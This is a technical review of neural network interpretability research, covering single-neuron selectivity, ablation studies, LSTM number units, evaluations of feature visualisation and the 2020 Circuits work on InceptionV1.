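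On a standard set of film reviews, a threshold on this single unit classified 92.30 per cent correctly, against 92.88 per cent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. The other units added little to what this one provided, but some of them might have carried the same information too. Radford and colleagues therefore went a little too far in suggesting that this unit held nearly all of the network's information about sentiment.

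Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit's value while the network wrote new reviews. Holding it at 1 made the reviews positive, and holding it at −1 made them negative, though some negative ones still contained a cheerful sentence. They published few samples and gave no success rate, but the effect is easy to see, and it is evidence that the unit influences the sentiment of the text rather than only correlating with it.

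It remained unclear why a network trained to predict characters should have one unit for sentiment. Radford and colleagues suggested that sentiment helps predict what comes next in a review, and that LSTM gates, which act on each cell separately, may make the network more likely to represent a feature in a single cell.

### Whether single neurons are special

All of these researchers looked at single neurons. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked at random combinations of neurons instead. If a layer has n neurons, its activations for an image x form a list φ(x) of n numbers. The images that most activate neuron i are those with the largest values of the ith number. Szegedy and colleagues chose a random direction v, which is a list of n random weights, and looked for the images with the largest weighted sum φ(x)·v.

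The images that most strongly activated random directions in activation space looked as coherent as those that most strongly activated single neurons. On handwritten digits, one neuron picked out digits with a diagonal stroke, and one random direction picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. The result was the same for photographs in AlexNet. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that meaning lies in the whole space of activations and that individual neurons are no better than random directions for inspecting it. If so, a coherent set of top images is weak evidence that a neuron is a natural part of the network's computation.

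Earlier researchers looked at the images that most activated a neuron or channel and judged by eye that they shared something. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced this judgement with a score. It used images in which people had labelled the pixels with colours, textures, objects and other concepts. The method, as described in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), marks where the top 0.5 per cent of a channel's activations over all the images occur. It compares these regions with the labels for each concept using intersection over union (IoU), the area that both cover divided by the area that at least one covers. A channel counts as a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

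In a collection of 10,000 pixels, the channel's top 0.5 per cent would cover 50 pixels. If lamps cover 150 pixels and 20 pixels belong to both, the union is 50 + 150 − 20 = 180 pixels. The IoU is then 20/180, or about 0.11, so the channel counts as a lamp detector.

Even a cut-off as low as 0.04 can be too high for large objects. If sky covers 2,000 pixels and all 50 of the channel's pixels are sky, the IoU is only 50/2,000 = 0.025, so a perfectly selective sky channel would fail. The test is lenient for small objects. An overlap of 8 pixels with the lamps would be enough, since 8/192 is just over 0.04, so a channel could count as a lamp "detector" even though its other 42 pixels lie elsewhere.

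Bau and colleagues used the score to test whether individual neurons match concepts better than arbitrary directions in activation space do. They took the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, which has 256 channels, and applied a random rotation to its activations. Each rotated channel is a weighted mixture of the original 256. For example, rotating two channels, one for lamps and one for sky, by 45 degrees gives (lamp + sky)/√2 and (sky − lamp)/√2. The rotation loses no information because it can be reversed. If neurons matched concepts no better than other directions, the rotated layer should have had about as many detectors as the original, though perhaps for different concepts.

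Rotating the representation reduced the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80 per cent, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the longer account of the work, reports that rotation did not affect how well the representation could tell categories apart. The alignment between neurons and concepts is therefore a real property of the trained network that classification accuracy alone cannot reveal.

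The two results conflict less than they seem to. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the images that activated each direction most, and a direction that mixes two concepts can appear to represent just one in those images. Suppose a direction is 0.8 × lamp + 0.6 × text, and both channels reach a maximum of 10 but never in the same image. Lamps can then score up to 8 and text only up to 6, so the top few images will all show lamps. A lower threshold also includes text, which reduces the overlap with lamps. Bau and colleagues' score uses many more activations, so it would be more likely to detect the mixture.

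People are also good at finding something in common among ten pictures, and Szegedy and colleagues would have counted "a loop at the lower left" as a success. *Network Dissection* scores a direction only on the concepts in its list, so it could underrate rotated channels that respond consistently to something without a label. Still, missing labels alone are unlikely to explain an 80 per cent drop. *Feature Visualization* similarly reports that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons did.

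Neurons are a better place to look for interpretable features than random directions, but the neuron for cats, foxes and cars suggests that some other set of directions might be better still. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) found more such mixtures in the fully connected layers near a network's output, including a neuron whose optimised image blended a yellow dog with a bathtub. *Feature Visualization* concluded that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units", and said that researchers had almost no idea how to choose better ones.

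### Responses without wiring

By 2017 researchers had many ways to find out what a neuron responded to. These methods did not show whether the network needed its interpretable neurons, which *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) and other studies soon examined. Later experiments also cast doubt on how reliable the optimised images were. Researchers had made even less progress on understanding how the network built these neurons.

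Erhan and colleagues compared activation maximisation with an earlier method that used the network's weights. The earlier method pictured a second-layer neuron by adding up the first-layer filters most strongly connected to it. It skipped the nonlinear function between the layers, left out all the weaker connections, and tended to find only parts of the patterns that activation maximisation found. Since activation maximisation also gave sharper pictures and worked at any depth, there was little reason to prefer the method based on connections.

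Karpathy and colleagues remarked that it is easy to write down weights that would make a cell track quotation marks, but they did not check whether the trained quote cell had such weights. Zeiler and Fergus's reconstructions of a dog-face channel in layer 4 emphasise the eyes and nose, but they do not show which layer 3 channels supply those features, or any that inhibit the response. A few years later, another group used a network's weights to explain a family of curve detectors.

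## Tests of whether interpretable neurons matter

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested whether neurons that respond reliably to one kind of thing, such as faces or lamps, matter more to a network than other neurons. They measured how selective each neuron was, then removed neurons one at a time. Removing a highly selective neuron usually hurt the network's performance no more than removing any other, which suggested that researchers had been studying the wrong neurons.

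### Class selectivity and overall performance

Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for classes, the categories that a network has to tell apart. For each unit, they took its average activation on the images of each class. They then compared the highest of these averages, M, with the unit's average over all the other classes, R:

selectivity = (M − R) / (M + R)

The index is 0 for a unit with the same average activation for every class and 1 for a unit that is active for only one class. A unit that averages 4 on cats and 2 on everything else scores 2/6, or about 0.33.

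They removed a unit by fixing its activation at zero for every input, then measured how much the network's loss (its error score) rose on images it had not seen in training. They did this for a small network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. If selective units mattered most, removing them should have raised the loss most. In the digit network, selectivity and the rise in loss were barely related, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. They also found no evidence that selective units mattered more in the ImageNet network.

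Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that had to memorise randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels as units were removed. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, the five that did best on new images lost less accuracy when units were removed than the five that did worst. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, made networks more robust to removals and their units less selective. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that methods such as activation maximisation may mislead researchers by focusing on single units.

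This claim goes beyond the results, because a class is not the same as a feature. A unit in the CIFAR-10 network might respond equally to the fur of cats, dogs, deer and horses and to nothing else. If it averages 4 on each of those classes, its average over the nine classes other than cats is 12/9, or 1.33, and its selectivity is 2.67/5.33 = 0.5, a middling score for a perfect fur detector. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured selectivity for features and that their results might not apply to it.

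### Damage to particular classes

Overall performance may also understate how much an interpretable unit matters. If removing a unit from a scene classifier lowers its accuracy on bedrooms by 50 percentage points and doesn't affect the other 364 classes, overall accuracy falls by only 50/365, or about 0.14 percentage points. A hard-to-interpret unit whose removal lowers accuracy on every class by half a point would look more than three times as important.

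Bolei Zhou, the first author of the 2014 study of object detectors, made this reply with three colleagues in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They removed units one at a time, as Morcos and colleagues had, but recorded the change in accuracy for every class. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class.

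The largest drop in accuracy among 365 classes, each with only 200 test images, will be partly luck. But the worst-hit classes matched what the removed units responded to, which luck would not explain. Zhou's group also rotated the layer's activations, as in *Network Dissection*, and removed random directions instead of units. The largest drops were smaller, so the damage from removing units was not just the effect of removing any direction.

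Zhou and colleagues confirmed that class selectivity is a poor guide to how much removing a unit lowers overall accuracy, but found it a fairly good guide to the largest drop in accuracy for any one class. The two studies are compatible because Morcos and colleagues asked whether selective units contribute more to average performance, while Zhou's group asked whether the network relies on them to recognise particular things. Whether it does also depends on training. When Zhou's group trained with dropout, randomly silencing half of the last convolutional layer's channels at each step, class-specific information spread across the units and fewer of them matched recognisable concepts.

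### Removing and activating groups of units

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested how few units a scene classifier depends on to recognise a class. The classifier had 512 units in its last convolutional layer. For each class, they ranked these units by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on the training images, then removed groups of them and measured accuracy on other images. The table below shows the results for ski resorts. The middle column gives accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing would get 50 per cent.

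| Units removed | Ski resort or not (%) | All 365 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| The other 492 | 77.7 | 2.1 |

Removing the top four units, which detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, lowered accuracy on ski resorts to 64.0 per cent. This is good evidence that the labels are meaningful, because the units were ranked only by how much removing them reduced accuracy. Averaged over all 365 classes, removing a class's top 20 units reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0 per cent, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 points. The units that were important to many classes were also the ones that best matched recognisable concepts, as one would expect if several scene classes can share a tree or snow detector.

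When an experimenter removes a unit from an image generator, the effect is visible in the pictures, whereas removing one from a classifier changes only its scores. Bau and colleagues studied a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained to produce photographs of churches. Its generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. They switched off the 20 units in one layer whose activity best matched the position of trees in the finished pictures. Across 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3 per cent, and the generator filled the gaps with the walls and windows that the trees would have hidden. The units therefore help to cause the trees, but other parts of the network must do so too, since nearly half of the tree area remained.

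When experimenters activated 20 door units, the effect depended on the location in the image. On a building, this produced a door whose size and style suited the wall, but on a tree or in the sky it changed almost nothing. The name "door unit" fairly describes what these units contribute, but later layers determine whether a door appears.

### Training networks to be less selective

Redundancy complicates all these experiments. If two units carry the same information, removing either one may have no effect, even if removing both would severely harm the network's performance. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that studies of selectivity may have disagreed because they relied on single-unit ablation. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Amjad and colleagues got the same result as Morcos and colleagues when they removed single units, but found selectivity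 mildly beneficial when they removed several together.

Leavitt and Morcos avoided ablation by adding a term to the training objective that penalised class selectivity. In a follow-up study, they found that less selective networks were more robust to naturalistic corruptions of their input images. These results are useful for designing networks, but they do not show whether an already trained network depends on its selective units. It may depend on a bed unit, for example, even if it could have been trained to work without one.

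### Predicting sentiment without the sentiment neuron

The sentiment neuron of Radford and colleagues is a good example of redundancy. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) trained classifiers to predict the sentiment of reviews from the activations of the same language model. On short extracts from film reviews, a classifier was 91.76 per cent accurate with all the units, 91.87 per cent without the sentiment neuron and 88.52 per cent with that neuron alone. On three other sets of reviews, leaving the neuron out lowered accuracy by between 0.5 and 0.7 percentage points. They also trained 1,000 classifiers on the film extracts, each using 100 randomly chosen units, and most of these did better than the sentiment neuron alone.

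So the network has plenty of information about sentiment outside this neuron, contrary to what Radford and colleagues had suggested. But Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new classifier each time and left the language model unchanged. The sentiment neuron was still active while the model read each review, and it could have passed information to the units that remained in the classifier. Their experiment shows that a classifier can work without the neuron, but testing whether the language model can would require switching the neuron off inside the model and checking its predictions.

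### Two units that remember singular and plural

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues tested whether individual units matter for subject-verb agreement. Their model had two layers of 650 LSTM units and had learned to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. In a sentence that begins "The boy near the cars", the model should give "greets" a higher probability than "greet", even though the nearest noun is plural. They generated 600 sentences for each combination of structure and grammatical number, set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn, and counted how often the model still preferred the correct verb.

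Units 776 and 988 stood out. The table shows the percentage of correct verbs, with a dash where accuracy fell by less than 10 per cent.

| Example | Intact model | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
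| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |

Unit 776 matters only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. Removing the relevant unit lowers accuracy to roughly chance when the sentence's two nouns differ in number. On a set of sentences taken from real text, removing 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9 to 75.3 per cent, but removing 988 had no comparable effect. Lakretz and colleagues could easily have missed unit 988 without the specially constructed sentences.

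They then looked at how the units work. An LSTM cell updates its stored value using a forget gate f, an input gate i and a candidate value g, as described earlier, and an output gate determines how much of the result other units can see. With made-up numbers that follow the pattern they found, unit 988 would process "The boy near the cars" like this:

1. At "boy", f is 0, which clears the old value, and i is 1. The candidate is −0.9, so the cell stores −0.9.
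2. At "near", f is 1 and i has fallen to 0.4. With a candidate of −0.6, the value becomes −0.9 − 0.24 = −1.14.
3. At "the" and "cars", f is 1 and i is 0. The value stays at −1.14, and the plural noun cannot overwrite it.
4. When the model has to predict the verb, the output gate opens and the unit outputs tanh(−1.14), or about −0.81. (The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1.)

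The unit's outgoing weights are negative to singular verbs and positive to plural verbs, so a negative output makes singular verbs more probable. Unit 776 works the same way for plural subjects. Only the input gate's slow closing in step 2 departed from the simplest scheme. Lakretz and colleagues speculated that it helps with compound nouns such as "car keys", where the second noun determines the number.

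The gates need a signal for when to close, so Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that track sentence structure. They fitted a regression to predict from the activations how many phrases were unfinished at each word. A few units had unusually large weights in the regression, and removing them together made agreement worse in most of the sentences with an intervening noun. One of them, unit 1150, became more active from the subject to the main verb and then dropped sharply, even when a relative clause with its own verb came between the two.

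Unit 1150's connections fit this role well. Its weights to the forget gates of units 776 and 988 were 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average incoming weight, and its weights to their input gates were 16.2 and 7.2 standard deviations below it. So while 1150 is active, it pushes their forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, which makes the number units hold their values. When its activity turns negative after the verb, the effect reverses and the number units can store new values.

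Removing either long-range number unit, 776 or 988, does not impair verb agreement in "The boy greets" because other, short-range units also encode grammatical number. Ten of these units follow the number of the most recent noun. Lakretz and colleagues trained a classifier to read the subject's number from all the units except 776 and 988. In sentences whose two nouns differed in number, the classifier was consistently wrong by the time the model reached the second noun. Removing the ten short-range units together hurt the model's performance on the easy sentences more than removing random groups of ten did. The long-range units were almost always right even when the model chose the wrong verb, perhaps because the short-range units had outweighed them.

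Lakretz and colleagues replicated their main results in models trained from different starting weights and with different settings. The weakest part of their account is the claim that unit 1150 controls the number units. They inferred this from the weights and the timing, but did not cut the connections to test whether the number units then failed. Even so, their account comes much closer to an explanation than the list of cells from Karpathy and colleagues. They describe what two units store, when they store it, which unit controls them and how they affect the next word, and they support much of this with ablation results.

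### How much people learn from optimised images

Ablation can show that a unit matters, but researchers also need to know what it responds to, and many relied on optimised images for this. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well such images help people predict a channel's activity. Participants saw images that activated a channel of InceptionV1 very strongly or very weakly, then judged which of two new photographs would activate it strongly.

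The ten participants in the main experiment were right 82 per cent of the time with optimised images, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With ordinary photographs, included as a baseline, they were right 92 per cent of the time and answered faster. In a second experiment with 23 participants, people with experience of image networks did no better than people without it. Channels hand-picked as especially interpretable gave only slightly better results than randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not significant.

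The task favours photographs because the new images were also photographs. People can also do it without knowing what causes the activation. Someone who thinks a fur detector responds to dogs' eyes will usually still choose the right photograph.

The Brendel Group's later experiment was designed to avoid this problem. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel, each with a square covering a different part. In one copy the square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. A person who mistakes fur for eyes should now often fail. The 323 online participants were divided among five conditions. Those who had seen optimised images were right 68 per cent of the time, those who had seen photographs or mixtures of the two 66 to 67 per cent, and those who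 had seen no examples 60 per cent. Optimised images helped a little compared with no examples, but had no clear advantage over photographs at the task they were supposed to be better for. These are averages over randomly chosen channels, and some channels were much easier to predict than others.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, raised the more basic problem that feature visualisations can be made misleading. A network could include a detector for the fine patterns that appear in optimised images but not in photographs. When it found those patterns, the detector could disconnect a car neuron from its usual inputs and connect it to a flower detector. The neuron would still respond to cars in photographs, but its optimised image would show a flower. A deliberately altered network gives little evidence of how often visualisations of ordinary networks mislead,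 but it does mean that a researcher should also check the neuron on real images, even when the optimised image is convincing.

### Where the question stands in 2026

Hu and colleagues write that selectivity and causal contribution are separate questions, which is the right lesson from these experiments. They also cite Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, alongside Morcos and colleagues as evidence that selectivity is a poor predictor of importance to the task. But Dipani and Ratan Murty used the activations of 35 trained image networks to predict brain-scan responses in people viewing the same photographs as the networks. Leaving out the units they found to be selective for faces, bodies or scenes had little effect on the predictions, and using only those units made them much worse. The experiment shows that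 the selective units are neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the brain's responses, but not whether the networks need them to recognise anything.

Testing the same network with two standard sets of images identified very different units as selective, so whether a unit counts as a "face unit" can depend on which images the experimenter used.

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, tested recognition by silencing groups of selective units in networks trained without category labels. Silencing different groups impaired recognition of different things. The Kempner Institute's *Contrastive Learning Explains the Emergence and Function of Visual Category Selectivity*, an account of the same research, gives the example of face-selective units: silencing them made the model worse at recognising dog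 breeds. These results agree with those of Zhou's group and Bau and colleagues, and extend them to networks trained without labels.

Whether it makes sense to remove single units may depend on details as small as the activation function. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) compares recurrent networks trained on several cognitive tasks. With softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, 74 per cent of units specialised in one of two tasks, compared with only 30 per cent with tanh. In the tanh networks, the separation between tasks was hard to see in single units but appeared in combinations of units, so an experimenter removing units one at a time could have concluded that it was absent.

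## The 2020 circuits proposal and why its questions could be answered

When Olah and colleagues published *Zoom In* in March 2020, researchers still disagreed about whether single neurons were meaningful. Some thought they were, and that this was almost too obvious to discuss, while others suspected that the well-known examples were mistakes. Olah and his five co-authors, all at OpenAI, wanted to study both the neurons and the connections between them in one network, InceptionV1. The online journal Distill hosted the project as a "thread" of short articles. The thread described the network's roughly 10,000 neurons as a large number, but manageable for a group.

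### Three claims

*Zoom In* made three claims about neural networks:

- **Features** are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, which are often just single neurons.
- **Circuits** are made of features and the weights that connect them.
- **Universality** means that similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

Olah and colleagues added that researchers can rigorously study and understand features and circuits. They called all three claims speculative and compared them to three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence for universality, and they thought that circuits research could survive if universality turned out to be false.

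The definition of a circuit also covers features that are spread over several neurons. If two features are directions a and b in neighbouring layers, and W is the matrix of weights between the layers, the connection between the features is aWbᵀ. For example, suppose a feature consists of two earlier neurons in equal parts, (0.5, 0.5), and their weights to a later neuron are 4 and 2. The feature's connection to that neuron is then 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.

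Interpretability researchers had no agreed way to tell good work from bad. Some wanted benchmarks for interpretability methods, and others wanted to test whether the methods helped users. Olah and colleagues suggested that researchers instead follow natural science and make claims about a network that an experiment could prove false. This is hard for a whole network but much easier for a small circuit, because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what will happen when its weights change.

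The claims about particular circuits meet this standard better than the three general claims do. For example, if a neuron is uninterpretable, a defender of the first general claim can always reply that the real features lie along other directions, so refuting that claim would take many failures.

### A catalogue of the first five layers

The group started with the five layers closest to the image, which contain 1,056 neurons. For each neuron, they looked at optimised images, dataset examples, the earlier neurons that fed into it and the later neurons it fed into. They then sorted the neurons into families, each a set of neurons in one layer that detect variations of the same thing, such as a curve at different angles.

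| Layer | Neurons | Some of the families |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Gabor filters (edges at a particular angle), colour contrasts |
| conv2d1 | 64 | complex Gabor filters, which tolerate small shifts of the edge |
| conv2d2 | 192 | lines (about a quarter of the layer), tiny curves, corners, textures |
| mixed3a | 256 | curves, small circles, triangles, black and white |
| mixed3b | 480 | object boundaries, spirals, fur parting in a given direction, crude heads |

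*Distill: Early Vision in CNNs*, a summary of the catalogue in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, reports that 85 per cent of the first layer's neurons fall into two categories. The fifth layer has over a dozen, more complicated categories.

Some of the neurons have very simple circuits. Almost all the large weights into the black-and-white detector are negative and come from colour detectors. If the detector had a bias of 1 and a weight of −3 on each colour neuron, for instance, it would output 1 for a grey patch and 0 once any colour neuron reached one third.

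Other neurons were harder to recognise. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and blurry patterns on the other. Nobody in the group had expected such a feature, but it makes sense because, in photographs with out-of-focus backgrounds, a change from sharp to blurry often marks the edge of an object. Boundary detectors in the next layer combine this cue with others, such as changes in colour.

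The catalogue's compilers suspected that some of their families were real, but called many others categories of convenience or said they had little confidence in them. They also asked whether the taxonomy might be helpful to people but ultimately arbitrary. They had studied a few neurons in enough depth to fill whole articles, but many others for only a few minutes. Many neurons in mixed3b seemed to be a step toward detecting animal parts but also responded to various other things, so no short description fitted them.

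Automatic labels were not clearly better than the compilers' own categories. When the compilers compared the two using *Network Dissection*, one mixed3b neuron correlated best with the label "cat", although it appeared to detect whiskers pointing left. Readers could check for cherry-picking by clicking on any neuron to see its 50 strongest connections to the layer before and the layer after.

Later research suggests that the catalogue missed things because it treated neurons as the units to classify. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same layers and found that at least some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help represent interpretable features.

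### The dog-head circuit

ImageNet has so many dog breeds that InceptionV1 needs many neurons for detecting dogs, including some for dog heads. *Zoom In* describes a circuit of these head neurons that spans four layers. Over three of the layers, there are two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each inhibits the other at every step. Both then excite neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way.

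A simplified version shows what the inhibition does. Let l be the evidence for a left-facing head and r the evidence for a right-facing one:

- left neuron = max(0, l − r)
- right neuron = max(0, r − l)
- head neuron = left neuron + right neuron

For a dog facing left, l might be 0.9 and r 0.2, because some of the fur and eyes fit either direction. The left neuron outputs 0.7, the right neuron 0 and the head neuron 0.7. For a jumble of eyes, fur and snouts, l and r might both be 0.9, and the head neuron would output 0. If the network added l and r instead, the jumble would score 1.8 and the real head 1.1.

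Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced this circuit, because the network could have ignored how the parts of a head were arranged and looked for a jumble of them. They noted that these parts also influence the later detectors by more direct routes, so the simplified version of the circuit doesn't describe the real neurons exactly.

The grids of weights fit the same account. Some neurons in the circuit detect a head with a neck, and their weights make them respond to the head only on the correct side. In the last step, the excitatory weights for left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions, so the snouts can meet at the same point. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) points out that the weights flip with the direction of the head.

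*Zoom In* promised to test this account by editing weights. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a conference talk later that year, Olah reported that removing the detector for right-facing heads with necks made the network misclassify animals facing right. The account predicts this kind of failure, which is more specific than a general loss of accuracy. But the slides give no figures and no results for animals facing left, which is the obvious comparison. None of the nine articles in the Circuits thread is about the dog-head circuit, so there is much less published evidence for it than for curve detectors.

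### Circuit motifs

The dog-head circuit is an example of what Olah and colleagues call "unioning over cases", in which a network detects several cases separately and then combines them. The complex Gabor filters in the second layer do this too. First-layer Gabor filters usually come in pairs with opposite weights, one for an edge dark on the left and one for an edge dark on the right. A complex Gabor filter is excited by both, so it responds to the edge whichever side is dark.

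A pattern that recurs in many circuits is called a motif, a term from systems biology. *Zoom In* lists two others, superposition and equivariance. In superposition, a network stores a feature across neurons that mainly do something else, as InceptionV1 does with one of its car features. Equivariance means that transforming the input has the same effect as switching between neurons. Rotating an image of a curve by the right amount, for example, makes one curve detector stop responding and the next in the family start.

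Equivariance can greatly reduce the number of weights a researcher has to study. Ten curve detectors in one layer and ten in the next have 100 grids of weights between them. If the weights depend only on the angle between the two curves, ten grids are enough, and the other 90 are rotated copies. In practice the copies are approximate. The detector for one orientation may be missing, or one neuron may have an extra connection, and someone who studies only those ten grids will miss these exceptions.

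Olah and colleagues also used equivariance to make a prediction. To test it, they trained a new network in which half of the neurons had to come in sets of 16 rotated copies. The network classified images very badly, but it developed many of the families they had seen in InceptionV1, including curve, boundary and fur detectors. The design guaranteed rotated copies but didn't determine what the neurons would detect, so this is reasonable evidence that the families are more than a product of how the researchers grouped neurons.

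Motifs are appealing in a network with millions of weights, but they are harder to find systematically than in biological networks. Olah acknowledged in his talk that the usual methods for finding motifs rely on networks with few connections, while in InceptionV1 nearly everything connects to everything in the next layer.

### Why these questions had answers

Neuroscientists had asked much the same questions about real brains and made slower progress. The Circuits articles give several reasons why an artificial image network should be easier to understand. Each reason is largely right, but most depend on conditions that other networks may not meet.

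**Researchers can read and change every weight.** A map of a brain's connections shows which neurons are connected, but not how strongly, or whether one excites or inhibits the other. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) notes that researchers who study artificial networks get this information without extra work. They can also record activations, and *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* says it is not unusual to do this for every neuron in a network across millions of images.

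However, access to a weight doesn't explain it. A weight of −3 from neuron 41 to neuron 212 can't be interpreted until someone finds out that neuron 41 detects fur and neuron 212 detects cars. Olah therefore described the task as two steps, first understanding all the neurons correctly and then understanding the weights between them. The second step depends on how well the first is done. If two connected neurons each have five unrelated meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can consider them separately.

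There are also too many weights to read. A mixed3b neuron with a 5×5 grid of weights for each of the 256 channels in mixed3a has 6,400 weights. Researchers usually look at the largest ones, and Voss and colleagues say they don't know how much the many small ones matter. Two hundred inputs that each contribute 0.01 add up to 2, which could easily determine whether a neuron is active.

**A neuron's total input is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs.** A researcher can therefore examine each earlier neuron's contribution separately. This separation is exact for adjacent layers but not when there is a ReLU in between, which happens even within what InceptionV1 treats as one layer. Many of its neurons receive their input through a bottleneck, a narrow set of channels that reduces the computation needed for the large grids. The Circuits researchers usually multiplied the weights on either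 side of the bottleneck together and ignored the ReLU between them.

Voss and colleagues give an example where this kind of shortcut fails. Let p be the amount of fine detail on the left of a patch and q the amount on the right. In simplified form, one high-low frequency detector outputs max(0, p − q), its mirror image outputs max(0, q − p), and a boundary detector adds the two. With the ReLUs, the sum is the size of the difference between p and q, which is what a boundary detector needs. Multiplying the weights leaves out the ReLUs and gives (p − q) + (q − p) = 0, so anyone relying on that result would miss the boundary detector's main input.

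Convolution lets weights be viewed as pictures, and a grid of positive weights in the shape of a curve is easy to recognise. It also gives the network one set of weights per feature, while a brain has tens of thousands of copies of the feature at different positions. Olah and colleagues call this a key ingredient in making it plausible to understand InceptionV1, and one of the least discussed advantages over neuroscience.

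This advantage depends on the network's design, though. The grids in conv2d1 have only one cell, so there is no picture to look at. In the last few layers of networks that average over all positions at the end, the weights mostly form horizontal bands, which reveal little about what a neuron detects. Language models have no such grids, so researchers who moved on to them had to find other ways to make weights readable.

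Early layers are close to the pixels. First-layer weights apply directly to red, green and blue, so researchers can display them as small images. The next few layers contain fairly few neurons, and their circuits are only a few steps deep. In his talk, Olah said that the group understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80 per cent coverage in early vision. If that coverage refers to the 1,056 neurons in the catalogue, the group understood about 850 of those, but only about 2,150, or a quarter, of the roughly 9,000 later neurons.

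The lower figure partly reflects where the group had spent its time, but the later layers also seem to be harder to understand. According to *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), superposition appears to be prevalent in mixed4a to mixed4e, the five layers after those in the catalogue. Success in early vision is therefore weak evidence that the same approach would work for the whole network.

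**Researchers can make any stimulus they like.** A program can draw thousands of curves with different angles, widths and backgrounds in seconds, and *Curve Detectors* gives this as one reason for choosing curves. The approach works best for things with a few measurable properties. Olah and colleagues suggested testing dog heads by rendering a 3D model from different angles, but acknowledged that such tests take much more effort for abstract features. Drawn stimuli also test only what somebody thought of drawing, which is a good reason to combine them with photographs and optimised images, as the group did when it assembled seven kinds of evidence for curve detectors.

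A small circuit allows exact predictions. If a researcher changes one weight by d, the total input to the next neuron changes by d times the earlier neuron's activation, regardless of the other inputs. As Olah and colleagues put it, statements about the behaviour of a small enough circuit become questions of mathematical reasoning.

This exactness is limited. Whether the neuron's output changes depends on whether its total, including all its other inputs, is above zero. Whether the network's answer changes also depends on every later layer. When the group removed the detector for right-facing heads, they could use their theory to choose which animals to check, but not to predict how many of them the network would misclassify.

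### The price of working this way

A statement about a circuit covers much less than a statement about the network's behaviour. Olah and colleagues accepted this narrower scope in exchange for rigour. They hoped, but had not shown, that with enough effort researchers could break statements about behaviour down into statements about circuits. In his talk, Olah said that nobody understood any non-trivial neural network, and he proposed the challenge of fully understanding just one. He also asked how anyone would formalise "fully understand".

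The work was also slow. *Zoom In* refers to thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons. The project's online discussion group had more than 300 members by the time of the talk, but only about 20 active participants and about ten researchers working on circuits. At that pace, it was hard to see how the approach could keep up with larger networks or each year's new ones. Olah listed scale as an open problem and suggested studying only the differences between a new network and one that researchers already understood.

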